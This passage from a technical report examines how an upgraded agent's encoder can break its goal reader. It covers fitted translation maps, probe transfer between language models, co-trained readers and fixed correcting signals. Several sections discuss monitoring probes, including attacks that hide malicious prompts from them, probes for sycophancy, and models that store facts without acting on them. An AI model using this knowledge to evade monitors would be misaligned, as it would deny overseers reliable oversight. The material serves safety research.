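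*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of this research, separates the hypothesis that minds converge on shared concepts from one mathematical description of those concepts as redundant information, since minds could converge even if that description is wrong. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the convergence itself, arguing that abstractions depend on the observer. The theorems don't rule this out, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents divide the world into the same observables. An agent that gains new sensors may divide it differently and find different natural latents. Its old goal is protected only if the new model still explains the old observables.

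A single latent is also too simple for most goals. Suppose a store has three shelves with two thermometers each. All six readings depend on the temperature of the room, and each pair also depends on conditions on its own shelf. In Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, a model uses a separate latent for each group of observables that share something. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026), if two models do this perfectly, they agree on each latent taken together with the broader ones above it. The agent could then recover the conditions on a shelf from the new model's latents for that shelf and the room combined, though perhaps not from the shelf's latent alone. The agreement theorem for natural latents is the special case with only one group.

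All this work is mathematical, and its relevance to trained networks is uncertain. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, one of the authors wrote that anyone applying the results directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused". *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* gives more reason for hope about experiments. Its author expects that as two views overlap less, the concepts they share will lose whole features one at a time rather than blur gradually, and suggests looking for this pattern in the representations that networks learn.

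## Fitting a translation from inputs shown to both modules

A new encoder may represent a room's temperature well but in a form the old reader can't decode. If the agent has kept its sensors and a copy of its old encoder, it can run the same stored signals through both encoders. Researchers call these shared inputs anchors. With enough anchors, the agent can fit a map from the new encoder's outputs to the old encoder's, so the old reader doesn't have to change.

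### How to fit the map

1. Choose anchors x₁ to xₙ from recorded signals. They should come from situations in which the builders trust the old encoder, such as cloudy days in the vaccine store.
2. Run every anchor through both encoders. The old one gives yᵢ = E(xᵢ) and the new one gives zᵢ = E′(xᵢ).
3. Center both sets of readings by subtracting their averages, ȳ and z̄.
4. Find the matrix R that brings the centered new readings as close as possible to the centered old ones.
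5. Put the map in front of the old reader, so that the score for a signal x becomes U(ȳ + R(E′(x) − z̄)).
6. Compare these scores with the old ones on signals that played no part in the fitting.

The main choice is which matrices to allow in step 4. If any matrix will do, the result is an affine map like the one that restored Dingeto's old probes. The orthogonal Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. It minimizes

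Σᵢ ‖R(zᵢ − z̄) − (yᵢ − ȳ)‖²,

the total squared distance between the translated readings and the old ones. This takes one direct calculation and no training. Let M = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ, a matrix that records how each old number varies with each new one. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, factors M into ASBᵀ, where A and B are orthogonal and S only stretches. Leaving out the stretch gives the best orthogonal matrix, R = ABᵀ.

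Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested such maps on ready-made image networks. He trained a classifier on each network's representation and connected it to the other networks. On photographs of 100 kinds of object, the classifiers scored 0.76 with their own network and 0.07 when connected directly to another. An affine map raised this to 0.68 and a Procrustes map to 0.71. On handwritten digits, the affine map scored 0.94 and the Procrustes map 0.91.

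A map this simple can connect networks with different designs. Maiorca (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* that networks trained on similar data have to learn the same distinctions, such as telling cats from vehicles, and that much of the difference between their codes comes from arbitrary choices of coordinates. Comparing the networks' codes for the same inputs shows how those choices differ.

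### A perfect fit can lose the goal

For the swapped encoder in the vaccine store, three anchors are enough.

| Anchor | Old reading | New reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dark, 10 °C | (6, 0) | (0, 6) |
| Lit (brightness 5), 4 °C | (0, 5) | (5, 0) |
| Dark, 4 °C | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The Procrustes calculation returns exactly the matrix that swaps the two numbers back. A dark store at 10 °C then scores −6 again, and the agent runs the cooler. (A swap is a reflection, so software that allows only rotations would miss it.)

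The fit depends on the third anchor. With only two anchors, the centered points lie on a single line, and two orthogonal maps fit them perfectly, the swap and a rotation of about 170 degrees. The rotation turns the new reading (0, 0) into (4.9, 5.9), so a store in perfect condition would score −4.9.

More anchors do not help if they all vary in the same way. Suppose the builders take their anchors from deliveries, when staff prop the door open and turn on the lights. The store gets warmer and brighter together, and the old readings include (2, 2) and (4, 4). The new encoder swaps the two numbers in each reading, which leaves these readings unchanged. A map that swaps the numbers back fits perfectly, but so does a map that leaves them alone. If the builders choose the second map, U will still use brightness in place of temperature, and the vaccines will spoil on the next warm night.

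A thousand deliveries would leave the same ambiguity, and a test on held-out deliveries would not reveal it. One recording of a warm, dark store would resolve it, because the old reading is (6, 0) and the new one, left unswapped, is (0, 6). Real anchors seldom lie exactly on a line, but if they depart from it by less than the noise in the readings, the noise determines which map fits better.

The ambiguity here comes from the sample of anchors, so the builders can remove it by choosing better ones, whereas in the mirror-image corridor no amount of experience could distinguish left from right. To fix an affine map between lists of d numbers, they need at least d + 1 anchors that together vary in every direction. A language model's representation may have 4,096 numbers, but researchers often use only a few hundred anchors. This leaves most directions undetermined, so the method works only if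 the reader mainly uses the directions in which the anchors vary.

### Joining one agent's encoder to another's controller

In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) tested fitted maps, a method they named SAPS, in agents that played CarRacing, a simple driving game seen from above. They cut each agent's single network into an encoder that processes the image and a controller that picks the action. They then connected encoders to controllers from other agents without further training.

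The anchors came from replaying one sequence of actions in two versions of the game, which paired each frame from one version with a frame from the other. Where the versions differed only in the color of the grass, the frames could be recolored instead. The table compares the average scores with those of a rival method, R3L, and of agents whose two parts were trained together.

| Encoder and controller | Joined directly | R3L | Fitted map | Trained together |
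|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from green-grass games, different training runs | 175 | 781 | 822 | 829 |
| Encoder from a distant camera, controller from the usual one | 152 | 527 | 714 | 872 |
| Encoder from normal driving, controller from a slow-driving task | 148 | 268 | 764 | 996 |

In the top row, the two agents had learned the same task with the same green grass and differed only in their random starting points. That difference made the controller nearly useless without the map, which restored almost the whole score. In the other rows, a larger loss remained after the map was applied, and the slow-driving score varied widely, with a standard deviation of 287.

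The method did much worse in LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft on a platform. Agents trained as a whole scored 221, while encoders and controllers scored −413 when joined directly and 19 with a fitted map. With a controller trained in weaker gravity, the mapped score was −242. Yet the translated readings were close to their targets, with an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.92 to 0.99 between matched frames in the two games, where 1 means that two readings point in exactly the same direction. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that even a slight mismatch sends the craft off course and crashes it, whereas a car that drifts can steer back.

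A translation therefore needs to be more accurate when the agent can't easily recover from errors. If a vaccine store gets a little warm for an hour, the agent can correct the error, as with the car. Freezing is more like the crash, because it permanently damages some vaccines.

The chosen anchors may also miss part of the range of inputs. The researchers assumed that a trained agent's play would provide a fairly complete range of frames, though they note that forcing it to explore more could help. The vaccine agent would have such a gap because it has few recordings of warm nights.

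### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

R3L does without a fitted map. It uses relative representations, which describe each input by how similar it is to each anchor:

z(x) = (sim(E(x), E(a₁)), …, sim(E(x), E(aₖ))).

The function sim is usually the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. Rotating or reflecting all of an encoder's outputs changes no angles, so both encoders give the same z(x). In the vaccine store example, the anchors are the warm dark store and the cold lit store. The old encoder reads a dark store at 10 °C as (6, 0). The cosines of this reading with the anchor readings, (6, 0) and (0, 5), are 1 and 0. The new encoder reads the same store as (0, 6), and the cosines with the new anchor readings, (0, 6) and (5, 0), are also 1 and 0.

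Cosines ignore length, however. A dark store at 7 °C also gives 1 and 0, so a reader could detect that the store was warm but not how warm. This matters less in a network with thousands of numbers, where length is only one property among many. The reader also has to be trained on relative representations from the start. A line of code written for the old encoder's output can't use them, whereas a fitted map requires no change to that code.

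Training an agent on relative representations adds another difficulty, because its encoder keeps changing. Each update changes the anchors' readings, which changes the inputs to a controller that is still learning. *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) stabilizes the anchors by replacing each anchor's reading with a running average of its past readings, using weights of 0.999 and 0.001. The printed formula gives the larger weight to the newest reading, which would hardly slow the anchors, so stabilizing them seems to require the reverse. With the larger weight on the old average, an anchor takes about 690 updates to move halfway to a new position.

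Agents trained this way drove about as well as ordinary ones on the standard task, but on the slow task they scored 624 and ordinary agents scored 996. In the Atari game Breakout, their score fell from 298 to 146 even before anyone exchanged parts. In Pong, intact agents of both kinds scored 20 or 21 out of 21. After an exchange, the averages were close to 0, with a spread of nearly 20 points, so some combinations won easily and others lost badly. Ricciardi and colleagues attribute this to the precision that Atari games require.

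### Moving probes between language models

The most detailed tests of translated readers use probes on language models. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between all 30 ordered pairs of six models, which came from four families and had 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each pair, they fitted a Procrustes map on 600 ordinary sentences that were unlabelled and unrelated to what the probes detected.

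They measured how much of each probe's AUC above 0.5, the level of guessing, remained after the move. For example, a probe whose AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.88 keeps 95%. Probes for harmful conversations, unsafe requests and hard mathematics problems kept 94% to 99.5%. Probes for true statements kept about 86%.

These figures are for the simplest probes, which use the direction between the average representations of the positive and negative cases. Logistic probes, which adjust every weight to separate the training examples, transferred less well on most tasks because they also use faint patterns that differ between models. In one comparison of lightly regularized probes, adding training examples raised the AUC on the original model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it on the new model from 0.72 to 0.62. An agent that expects to replace its encoder may therefore do better with a simpler probe.

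All these probes detect properties of the text. Alpman and Altun also tried to detect sycophancy, which here means that a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Scores fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes and from 0.78 to 0.71 for the simpler probes.

Part of the reason is that different models give in on different prompts. On a shared set of prompts designed to push a model off its answer, the simple probes scored 0.91 at predicting their own model's behavior. They scored 0.80 at predicting another model's behavior, both when they still read their own model and after translation to the other one. Translation therefore lost almost nothing, and the drop came from predicting a different model's behavior. For the logistic probes, the same three scores were 0.91, 0.71 and 0.53, so translation also lowered their score considerably.

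When a self-improving agent upgrades itself, translation affects goals about the world differently from checks on the agent. The upgrade doesn't change the room's temperature, so a translated temperature reader still measures the same fact. But the upgrade does change the agent, so a reader that predicts whether the agent will deceive its builders still describes the old version.

Bakker and Louizos (2026) got similar results with relative representations in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They combined all of a model's layers into one long list and measured its angles to 300 or 600 anchors. On average, probes trained on one model kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUC on others. These probes also held up better after fine-tuning than ordinary probes did.

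A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.948 when moved to a 70-billion-parameter one, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the large model itself. A probe moved from the large model to the small one barely beat guessing. This difference favors upgrades, which usually go from weaker models to stronger ones.

But a translation can fail without warning. Translated probes that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model reached 0.785, so the translated probes failed to detect information that was there. Bakker and Louizos leave methods for predicting such failures to future work.

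Alpman and Altun tested translated probes against deliberate evasion by allowing an attacker 20 attempts to add text that would hide a malicious prompt from a probe. With the alarm threshold set so that 1% of harmless prompts triggered it, the translated probes caught 50% of the attacks and probes trained on the new model caught 83%.

If people can label a few dozen new cases, training a new reader may be simpler. Alpman and Altun found that a translated probe was worth about 4 to 57 labeled examples, depending on the task, and they recommend retraining whenever the original labeled texts are available. Translation is more useful for goals that people find slow or expensive to judge.

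### Why a closer fit can be a worse translation

The map that reproduces the old readings most closely may not be the best choice. Alpman and Altun compared Procrustes with more flexible maps, and every one of the flexible maps matched the old readings better but made the probes perform worse.

| Map fitted on 600 sentences | Similarity to old readings on held-out sentences | AUC of the translated probes |
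|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.60 | 0.878 |
| Rotation after equalizing the spread in all directions | 0.68 | 0.851 |
| Ridge regression (an affine map with a penalty on large weights) | 0.71 | 0.846 |
| Kernel ridge regression (a curved version) | 0.71 | 0.827 |
| Small neural network | 0.67 | 0.812 |

With 20,000 sentences, ridge regression increased its lead in similarity (0.80 against 0.65), but its probes were still worse (0.870 against 0.891), so too little data does not explain this result.

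This happened because the anchors were ordinary sentences, and about 97% of their variation lay in a quarter of the available directions. A flexible map can reduce its average error by getting those directions right and shrinking the rest, where errors add little to the average. Ridge regression kept the quarter with the most variation at 88% of its proper size but shrank the quarter with the least to about 12%. Roughly 40% of the probe for hard mathematics problems, by squared weight, lay outside the quarter with the most variation. Procrustes can't shrink anything, so it preserves signals that rarely appear in the anchors.

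In a well-run vaccine store, the brightness changes daily but the temperature hardly changes. If a ridge map shrank the temperature error to 12% of its true size, a store at 10 °C would score about −0.7 instead of −6. As with the Fahrenheit readings, this would cause harm if the score also counted the price of electricity, because the agent would be willing to pay only about an eighth as much for cooling.

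This seems to conflict with Dingeto's finding that a pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, while an affine map recovered all of it. The choice of anchors may explain the difference. When Alpman and Altun took their anchors from the same kinds of text as the tests, a ridge regression that predicted the old probe's score directly did as well as Procrustes (0.903 against 0.902). With ordinary sentences as anchors, it had done about 0.03 worse than Procrustes. A flexible map is apparently safe when the anchors vary in the ways that matter to the reader, and a rotation is the better choice when they might not.

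Variety also matters more than quantity. In a test on unfamiliar kinds of malicious prompts, fitting the translation on 600 sentences from one source gave an AUC of 0.781, and using 5,000 gave 0.849. A mixture of 600 samples of prose, code, dialogue and other languages gave 0.887.

### Fifty upgrades in a row

A self-improving agent will replace its encoder many times. It can fit a map from each version to the one before, then pass a reading back through every map until it is in the format U takes as input. Or it can keep the original encoder and fit a single map from the newest version directly to it.

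Alpman and Altun tested short chains, in which a probe moved from one model to another through a third. They made 24 chains from four models and compared each with a direct move between the same end points. Across five tasks, the median chain kept 95.7% to 99.9% of the direct move's above-chance AUC, but the worst chain kept only 47.1%.

Nobody in these experiments tried dozens of upgrades in a row. If each upgrade keeps 99% of what it receives and the losses compound, about 60% remains after 50 upgrades (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). At 95.7% per upgrade, half is gone after 16. At 99.9%, about 95% remains after 50.

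Losses may not multiply so simply. Suppose each of 50 maps is off by 1 degree. If all the errors point the same way, they add up to 50 degrees. If they point in random directions in a high-dimensional space, they are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the total is only about 7 degrees. A systematic fault, such as always taking anchors from deliveries, is therefore much more dangerous than random noise of the same size.

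Companies already use chains on a smaller scale. Many teams may build models on one shared representation of products or users, and updating it breaks all those models. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a linear map from each new version to the previous one. In live tests, the mapped representation worked as well as the old version.

Hu, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings*, combine such maps to reach any earlier version. Errors can grow as the maps accumulate, so they add a training term to counteract this, and they report almost perfect compatibility after several updates. But they train each map together with its encoder, so training also shapes the encoder to stay translatable, whereas fitting a map afterwards leaves the encoder unchanged.

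Hu and colleagues consider it ideal but impractical to keep every old version, because a company would have to process billions of items with each one. A single agent has much less to process, because it needs to run the original encoder only at each upgrade, and only on the anchors.

A direct map also avoids losing information that is missing from an intermediate version. If version 10 did not represent the temperature of the lowest shelf, a chain of maps through it would lose that information, even if the original and version 11 both had it. *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems* (2021) addresses a similar problem in converting stored descriptions of images from one version to the next. It found that storing extra information about each image alongside its main description was crucial over a series of updates.

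The original encoder may cope badly with situations that did not exist when the builders trained it, and it may come to differ so much from the newest version that a simple map no longer fits. Even so, from the 11th upgrade onward, a direct map that kept only 90% would preserve more than a chain that kept 99% at each step. A direct map also reproduces the original's mistakes wherever the anchors include them, so the builders should still leave sunny afternoons out of the anchors.

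The agent can also fit both the chain and the direct map and compare them. If they give different scores for the same night, at least one is wrong, and the builders can check the room before the upgrade goes ahead. Agreement is weaker evidence that the maps are right, because anchors with the same gap would cause the same error in both.

Direct fitting is no longer possible once an infrared camera replaces the thermometer. Every later translation then has to go through the map fitted while both sensors were running. That map is the only one in the chain that can't be refitted later, so the month of joint recording should include some warm, dark nights.

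## Holding part of the system fixed, or training the reader along with it

A fitted translation repairs a reader after its encoder has changed. Designers can also decide in advance which parts of an agent may change, so that an upgrade leaves less to repair. They can keep using the old encoder to evaluate outcomes, train the reader and the network together, give the agent fixed signals that keep correcting its learned readers, or let it retrain only the part that makes predictions.

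### Judging with the old encoder

Suppose the vaccine agent keeps its original encoder E and its reader U for scoring, and uses the new components for prediction. For each plan, the new world-model forecasts the raw signals that the thermometer and camera would produce. E turns those signals into its usual two numbers, and U scores them. The swap cannot do harm, because the new encoder's numbers never reach U. The agent still gains from the upgrade, since it may predict a delivery or a power cut that its old model would have missed.

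This requires a world-model that forecasts signals in a form E can take as input. Many recent models predict only their own latent representations, so an agent using one would again need a fitted translation.

The goal is also limited to what E can represent. If E outputs only the room's temperature, the agent will ignore frozen vials even when its new model predicts them. The diamond agent is an extreme case. The agent also keeps the old encoder's errors, including the one that causes overcooling on sunny afternoons.

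A better model can also find plans that E evaluates incorrectly. The new model might predict that taping a cold pack to the thermometer will bring the reading down to 4 °C within a minute, using less electricity than an hour of cooling. The old model would never have produced this plan because it didn't represent the thermometer's casing. The old encoder was accurate enough for the plans the old model could generate.

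Even random errors become a problem when the agent searches widely. Suppose many plans would each leave the store 6 °C too warm, and E's reading of each forecast is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the agent picks the best-looking of 20 plans, the store will on average be about 1.9 °C warmer than E's reading suggested. With 10,000 plans, the gap is about 3.9 °C.

Freezing an encoder also doesn't keep it accurate in new situations. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested world-models on tasks in which every position and action was familiar from training but the combinations were rare. For example, they trained models on recordings of an agent pushing a T-shaped block, then asked for plans that avoided the block. To separate failures of perception from failures of prediction, they also trained predictors that received exact positions instead of images.

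On tasks without contact, the predictors with exact positions planned as well as before or better, while the models that worked from images, two of which had frozen, ready-made encoders, often did worse. When a task needed precise contact with an object, even exact positions did not prevent failure. Nam and colleagues conclude that perception is part of the problem, because new combinations of familiar things can produce images unlike any in the training data. Similarly, the vaccine agent's old encoder may misread a store that is warm and dark, even if its training data included warm, bright deliveries and cold, dark nights.

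### Training the network to stay readable

U failed after the swap because it took no part in the training that produced the new encoder. In July 2026, Dingeto proposed a way to include readers, called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). During training, small linear layers called heads read the network's activations h and try to predict labels y that come from outside the network. Their error becomes part of the loss:

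total loss = language-modeling loss + w × (error of the heads in predicting y from h).

The weight w sets how much readability counts. An update that makes the labelled facts harder to read raises the loss, and later updates tend to reverse it because the correction passes through the heads into the network. The heads also adjust as the code changes, so they don't become outdated the way frozen probes do.

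RECAP rewards correct classifications, so making a warm store look cold does not increase the network's reward, provided that the labels are right. In contrast, training a network until a probe classifies its answers as harmless rewards that classification even when it is wrong.

Dingeto tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The labels recorded which of a chosen set of words had appeared in the last 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a program could produce them from the text. Because the network might have learned an encoding that only the heads could read, Dingeto measured the results with independent probes fitted afterwards. With 8 or 64 chosen words, the probes reached an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 in the successful settings, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 on a network trained without heads.

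The best setting for 64 words raised the language-modeling loss by 0.010 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average, though the uncertainty range for this estimate includes zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, or 13% to 18% less probability. The layer had only 768 numbers, so keeping 512 separate facts readable may have left less room for other information.

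The first attempt with 512 words failed. Most of the words were rare, so the heads achieved a low training loss by always predicting "absent", but the independent probes showed that nothing had become readable. Giving rare positive cases more weight removed the shortcut and restored an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. The same shortcut could arise with a vaccine store that is almost never warm, and an engineer who checked only the heads' training loss would miss it.

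RECAP has to continue for as long as the network is training. When Dingeto removed the heads, independent probes soon lost most of their advantage. Applying the extra loss at every tenth step was enough for the probes to keep identifying the correct word among 64 in 89% of cases.

The protection also covers only what someone chose to label. For words just outside the 64 chosen ones, probes did no better on the RECAP network than on the ordinary one (0.66 against 0.70). An agent trained to keep temperature readable might therefore lose the ability to read humidity, so its builders would have to know beforehand that humidity mattered.

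A planner will look for outcomes that its reader overrates, so it matters how well a reader handles inputs chosen to fool it. In one of Dingeto's tests, an adversary made true claims about which words had appeared false by swapping in the plausible word that the probe was most likely to accept. The probe on the RECAP network still distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.909, while the probe on the ordinary network fell to 0.242, which is worse than guessing. This is encouraging, but the adversary could only choose among words and couldn't alter the activations.

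Finally, a network can store a fact without using it. Replacing the activations that held the labelled facts hardly changed the model's behavior. This seriously limits a monitor, because the facts it reads could be accurate while the model's decisions depend on something else. The problem matters less for an agent whose planner takes its scores directly from the trained reader.

When an agent trains its encoder and reader together, the labels determine its goal. If the labels come from a thermometer that reads 3 °C too high in the sun, joint training will produce an encoder and a reader that are fully compatible with each other but reproduce the thermometer's error.

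### Fixed signals that correct learned readers

Because labels run out when training ends, an agent that keeps learning needs a source that supplies them for as long as the agent operates. One theory holds that animals are born with such a source.

AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. According to an essay in Asterisk, the learning subsystem consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It starts with almost no knowledge and gradually builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely hard-wired. It triggers innate reactions such as crying or fleeing, and supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem.

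The steering subsystem cannot interpret the learned model directly. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire may feel ashamed, but evolution could not have built in the concept of a scientist or specified in advance which neurons would represent it. Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors connect the two. Each one receives many inputs from the learned model and learns to predict one signal of the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps. Inputs that don't help the prediction lose their influence.

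A Thought Assessor is a reader in this report's sense, but it has an advantage over U because it can correct itself when the learned model changes how it represents a situation. The change makes the assessor's predictions wrong, and the assessor adjusts by comparing them with the steering subsystem's actual reaction. This depends on the steering subsystem having its own information about the world. The superior colliculus, part of the midbrain, detects movement, faces and threats without relying on what the cortex has learned.

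The vaccine agent could copy this arrangement. It would keep its thermometer, wired to a fixed piece of code, and train a reader on the encoder's output to predict what the thermometer will show. It needs the reader because the thermometer measures only the present temperature, while a planner has to score future outcomes. If an upgrade swaps the encoder's two numbers on a warm night, the reader reports an error of 0 °C while the thermometer shows 6 °C. If each comparison removes a tenth of the remaining difference, the difference will fall below 0.5 °C after 24 comparisons.

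Yann LeCun proposed a similar division for AI in 2022. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the agent minimizes a two-part measure of discomfort. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and responds to immediate problems, such as damage to the agent. The critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost. LeCun keeps the intrinsic cost permanently fixed to prevent behavioral collapse or "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", as quoted in Byrnes's critique, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

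Even an unchangeable cost function has the same problem as U if it takes its inputs from a perception module that keeps learning. The intrinsic cost can anchor the critic only if its inputs are fixed too, as they are in Byrnes's account. The cost can then respond only to what simple, unchanging detectors can pick up.

We don't yet know whether signals this simple can supervise complex goals. The main evidence that they can is that human children develop pride, friendship and a sense of humor. Asterisk also describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which one simple signal leads to more complex concepts. The model has an innate detector for events in which one thing makes another move, and it uses those events to learn what hands look like. Because people usually look at what their hands are doing, the model can then combine hand detection with an innate face detector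 to learn to tell where someone is looking.

Byrnes's specific theory has less support. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of a learning center. These findings fit the theory, but they don't show that Thought Assessors exist, and Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

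One difficulty is that every assessor needs a reaction to predict, and something hard-wired has to recognize when that reaction is due. A fixed detector could do this for tears or a racing heart, but it's hard to see how one could recognize deception. An assessor also learns only what tends to precede its signal, so it treats two different thoughts alike if both lead to goosebumps. In the vaccine store, the reader can learn about warmth from a thermometer and about spoiled vaccine from a laboratory test some weeks later, but it couldn't learn from any simple instrument that a supplier had forged a certificate.

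Errors in the fixed signal also carry over to the reader, because a capable reader will learn to predict the thermometer's error in the sun. A planner can also manipulate the signal, as in the glass of water example. Continual correction keeps the reader's output matched to the thermometer, so it helps protect the vaccines only while the thermometer measures the room's temperature accurately.

### Retraining only the predictor

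Many changes that an agent has to cope with don't affect its perception. If the cooler's fan wears out, the vaccine agent's encoder still represents the room correctly, and only the agent's forecasts are wrong. The agent could leave its encoder and goal alone and retrain just the predictor, the part of the world-model that forecasts what an action will do.

Researchers tested this in 2026 on world models that use LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Such a model predicts how its encoder will represent the next image, rather than the image itself. The agent predicts the results of many possible action sequences, starts the one whose predicted result is closest to its target, and observes what happens. The difference between the predicted and actual representations is the error for a small update, which needs no labels.

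*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) introduced this loop in June. *Adapt for Planning, not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) and *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presented variants in October. In November, *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed why the updates help and proposed another method.

| Work | What changes during use | Planning target | What the agent keeps after each attempt |
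|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Usually the last layers of the predictor and encoder | A picture of the goal | Nothing |
| Mete and colleagues | Part of the predictor, with or without the encoder's last layers | A picture of the goal, encoded afresh for every plan | Nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues | The predictor, including the layers that encode actions | The score from a frozen reader | All updates |
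| Niu and colleagues | The predictor | A picture of the goal, read by a frozen encoder | Only the slow updates |

The setup used by Zhang and colleagues is the closest to the vaccine store's. They trained a reader to predict a task's score from the encoder's output, then froze both. With perception and goal fixed, the planner could improve only by predicting better. They changed how simulated robots responded to commands, for example by rotating the direction of every movement. After 500 attempts, prediction errors had fallen by 83% on average, and the best planning score had risen from 0.267 to 0.678 out of 1. They say the method is not designed for changes in what the agent sees or should value.

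A goal stored as a picture has a different advantage, because the agent can encode it again after the encoder changes. The score is the distance between the representations of the goal and the current observation, and swapping the coordinates of both or rotating both in the same way doesn't change that distance. Suppose the vaccine agent's target is a recording of the dark store at 4 °C. The swapped encoder maps the target to (0, 0) and tonight's warm store to (0, 6), so the distance is still 6 and the agent runs the cooler.

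Such a goal also has weaknesses. The picture shows that the light is off, so the agent will try to keep the store dark as well as cold. An encoder that stretches some directions changes how much each difference counts. In the worst case, the encoder gives every image the same representation, so every state matches the goal perfectly. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues prevent the update from moving the representation that the predictor is trying to match. Removing this safeguard made little difference, apparently because they took only one small step at a time and changed only the last layers.

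Mete and colleagues add a second term to the loss, which rewards the model for predicting that its candidate plans will get close to the goal. This term can make predictions too optimistic, but it affects only the predictor, so the encoder doesn't learn to make the present look like the goal. When a prediction is overconfident, the agent tries the plan, which either succeeds or produces an outcome that corrects the model. Under changed conditions, this method raised the success rate by an average of 13.5 percentage points over a frozen model, compared with 6.9 for updates based on prediction error alone. In the vaccine store, though, each failed attempt might ruin a batch of vaccine.

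Their results also give an idea of how much freezing the encoder lowers success. When updates used prediction error alone, adapting the encoder's last layers as well as the predictor raised success by a further 1 to 4 points in four of the five tests with altered images. With the optimistic term, adapting those layers made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues found a clearer benefit from adapting the encoder when images or maze layouts changed. When only the shape of an object changed, adapting the predictor alone was enough.

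Neither kind of update gives the agent new concepts. When Wang and colleagues trained a decoder to turn the model's predictions back into pictures, a red block that the agent was pushing could come out gray, the color of the block in training. They conclude that the original representation limits what the updates can achieve.

Niu and colleagues show with a short calculation that freezing the encoder and the goal doesn't keep the effective goal completely fixed either. Suppose an action would lead to the representation z, but the model predicts z + b, where the error b is the same for every action. The planner minimizes the distance between z + b and the goal g, which equals the distance between z and g − b, so it in effect aims for g − b. If the vaccine agent's model always predicts 2 °C too cold, the agent will choose plans that it expects to bring the store to 4 °C but that leave it at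 6 °C.

In tests with two of the block shapes, Niu and colleagues found that correcting this shared error produced most of the updates' benefit. *AdaJEPA* raised success from 37% to 65%, and adding only its shared correction to a frozen model's predictions achieved 62%. But reusing a fixed correction from the previous attempt reduced success to 31%, below the frozen model, because much of the error was specific to one attempt. Their own method therefore discards its fast corrections after each attempt and keeps only what it learns slowly from many. Across all seven shapes, it succeeded 78% of the time with the same planner, compared with 65% for *AdaJEPA*.

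New observations can correct the predictor but not the encoder that processes them. If the encoder represents the room incorrectly, the predictor will learn to forecast that incorrect representation.

More accurate predictions also don't always produce better plans. In an *AnyGoal* task that involved moving between places in two connected rooms, predictions were more accurate for the new goals than for the original ones, yet models that worked from images planned worse. On a similar two-room task, Mete and colleagues found that updating the model lowered success under altered images from 61% to 57–58%, with or without the optimistic term, and they don't yet know why.

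### What each design gives up

| Design | What stays fixed | What can improve | Capability given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the old encoder | The old encoder and its reader | All prediction | Valuing anything the old encoder can't represent |
| Train the reader with the network | The source of the labels | The encoder and the reader | Some predictive accuracy, and any learning without labels |
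| Correct readers with fixed signals | A few simple detectors | The encoder, the world-model and the readers | Goals that no simple detector can teach |
| Retrain only the predictor | The encoder and the goal | Forecasts of what actions do | Any improvement in perception |

Retraining only the predictor required the fewest resources of these methods in the experiments, but the conditions favored it. The tasks were simulated, the encoder could already represent the goals, and no one replaced a sensor. An agent that isn't allowed to improve its perception can't correct for sunlight on a thermometer, however well it predicts.

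An agent that keeps judging outcomes with its old encoder can't value anything that only its new encoder perceives, and this loss grows with every upgrade. That might be acceptable for an agent managing a vaccine store, where the goal is simple and the old sensors cover most of it. But an agent meant to look after people's health would give no weight to any illness that doctors identified after its first encoder was built.

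Joint training and fixed signals let the reader improve with the encoder, but they need something reliable to learn from. The figure of 0.010 nats for 64 facts excludes the cost of labels, which were free because the facts were words in a text. Laboratory tests of vaccines cost money, and people's judgments of whether an outcome was good are even slower and more expensive to get.

The builders can reduce these losses by combining the designs. They could keep the thermometer as a fixed signal, use its readings on cloudy days to train a reader along with the new encoder, and run the old encoder alongside the new one for comparison. The agent could then use an infrared camera for its forecasts from the first day. But it would have no good reason to trust the camera over the thermometer on a sunny afternoon until someone had measured the room's temperature on a few such afternoons.

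## Telling a corrected reading from a corrupted one

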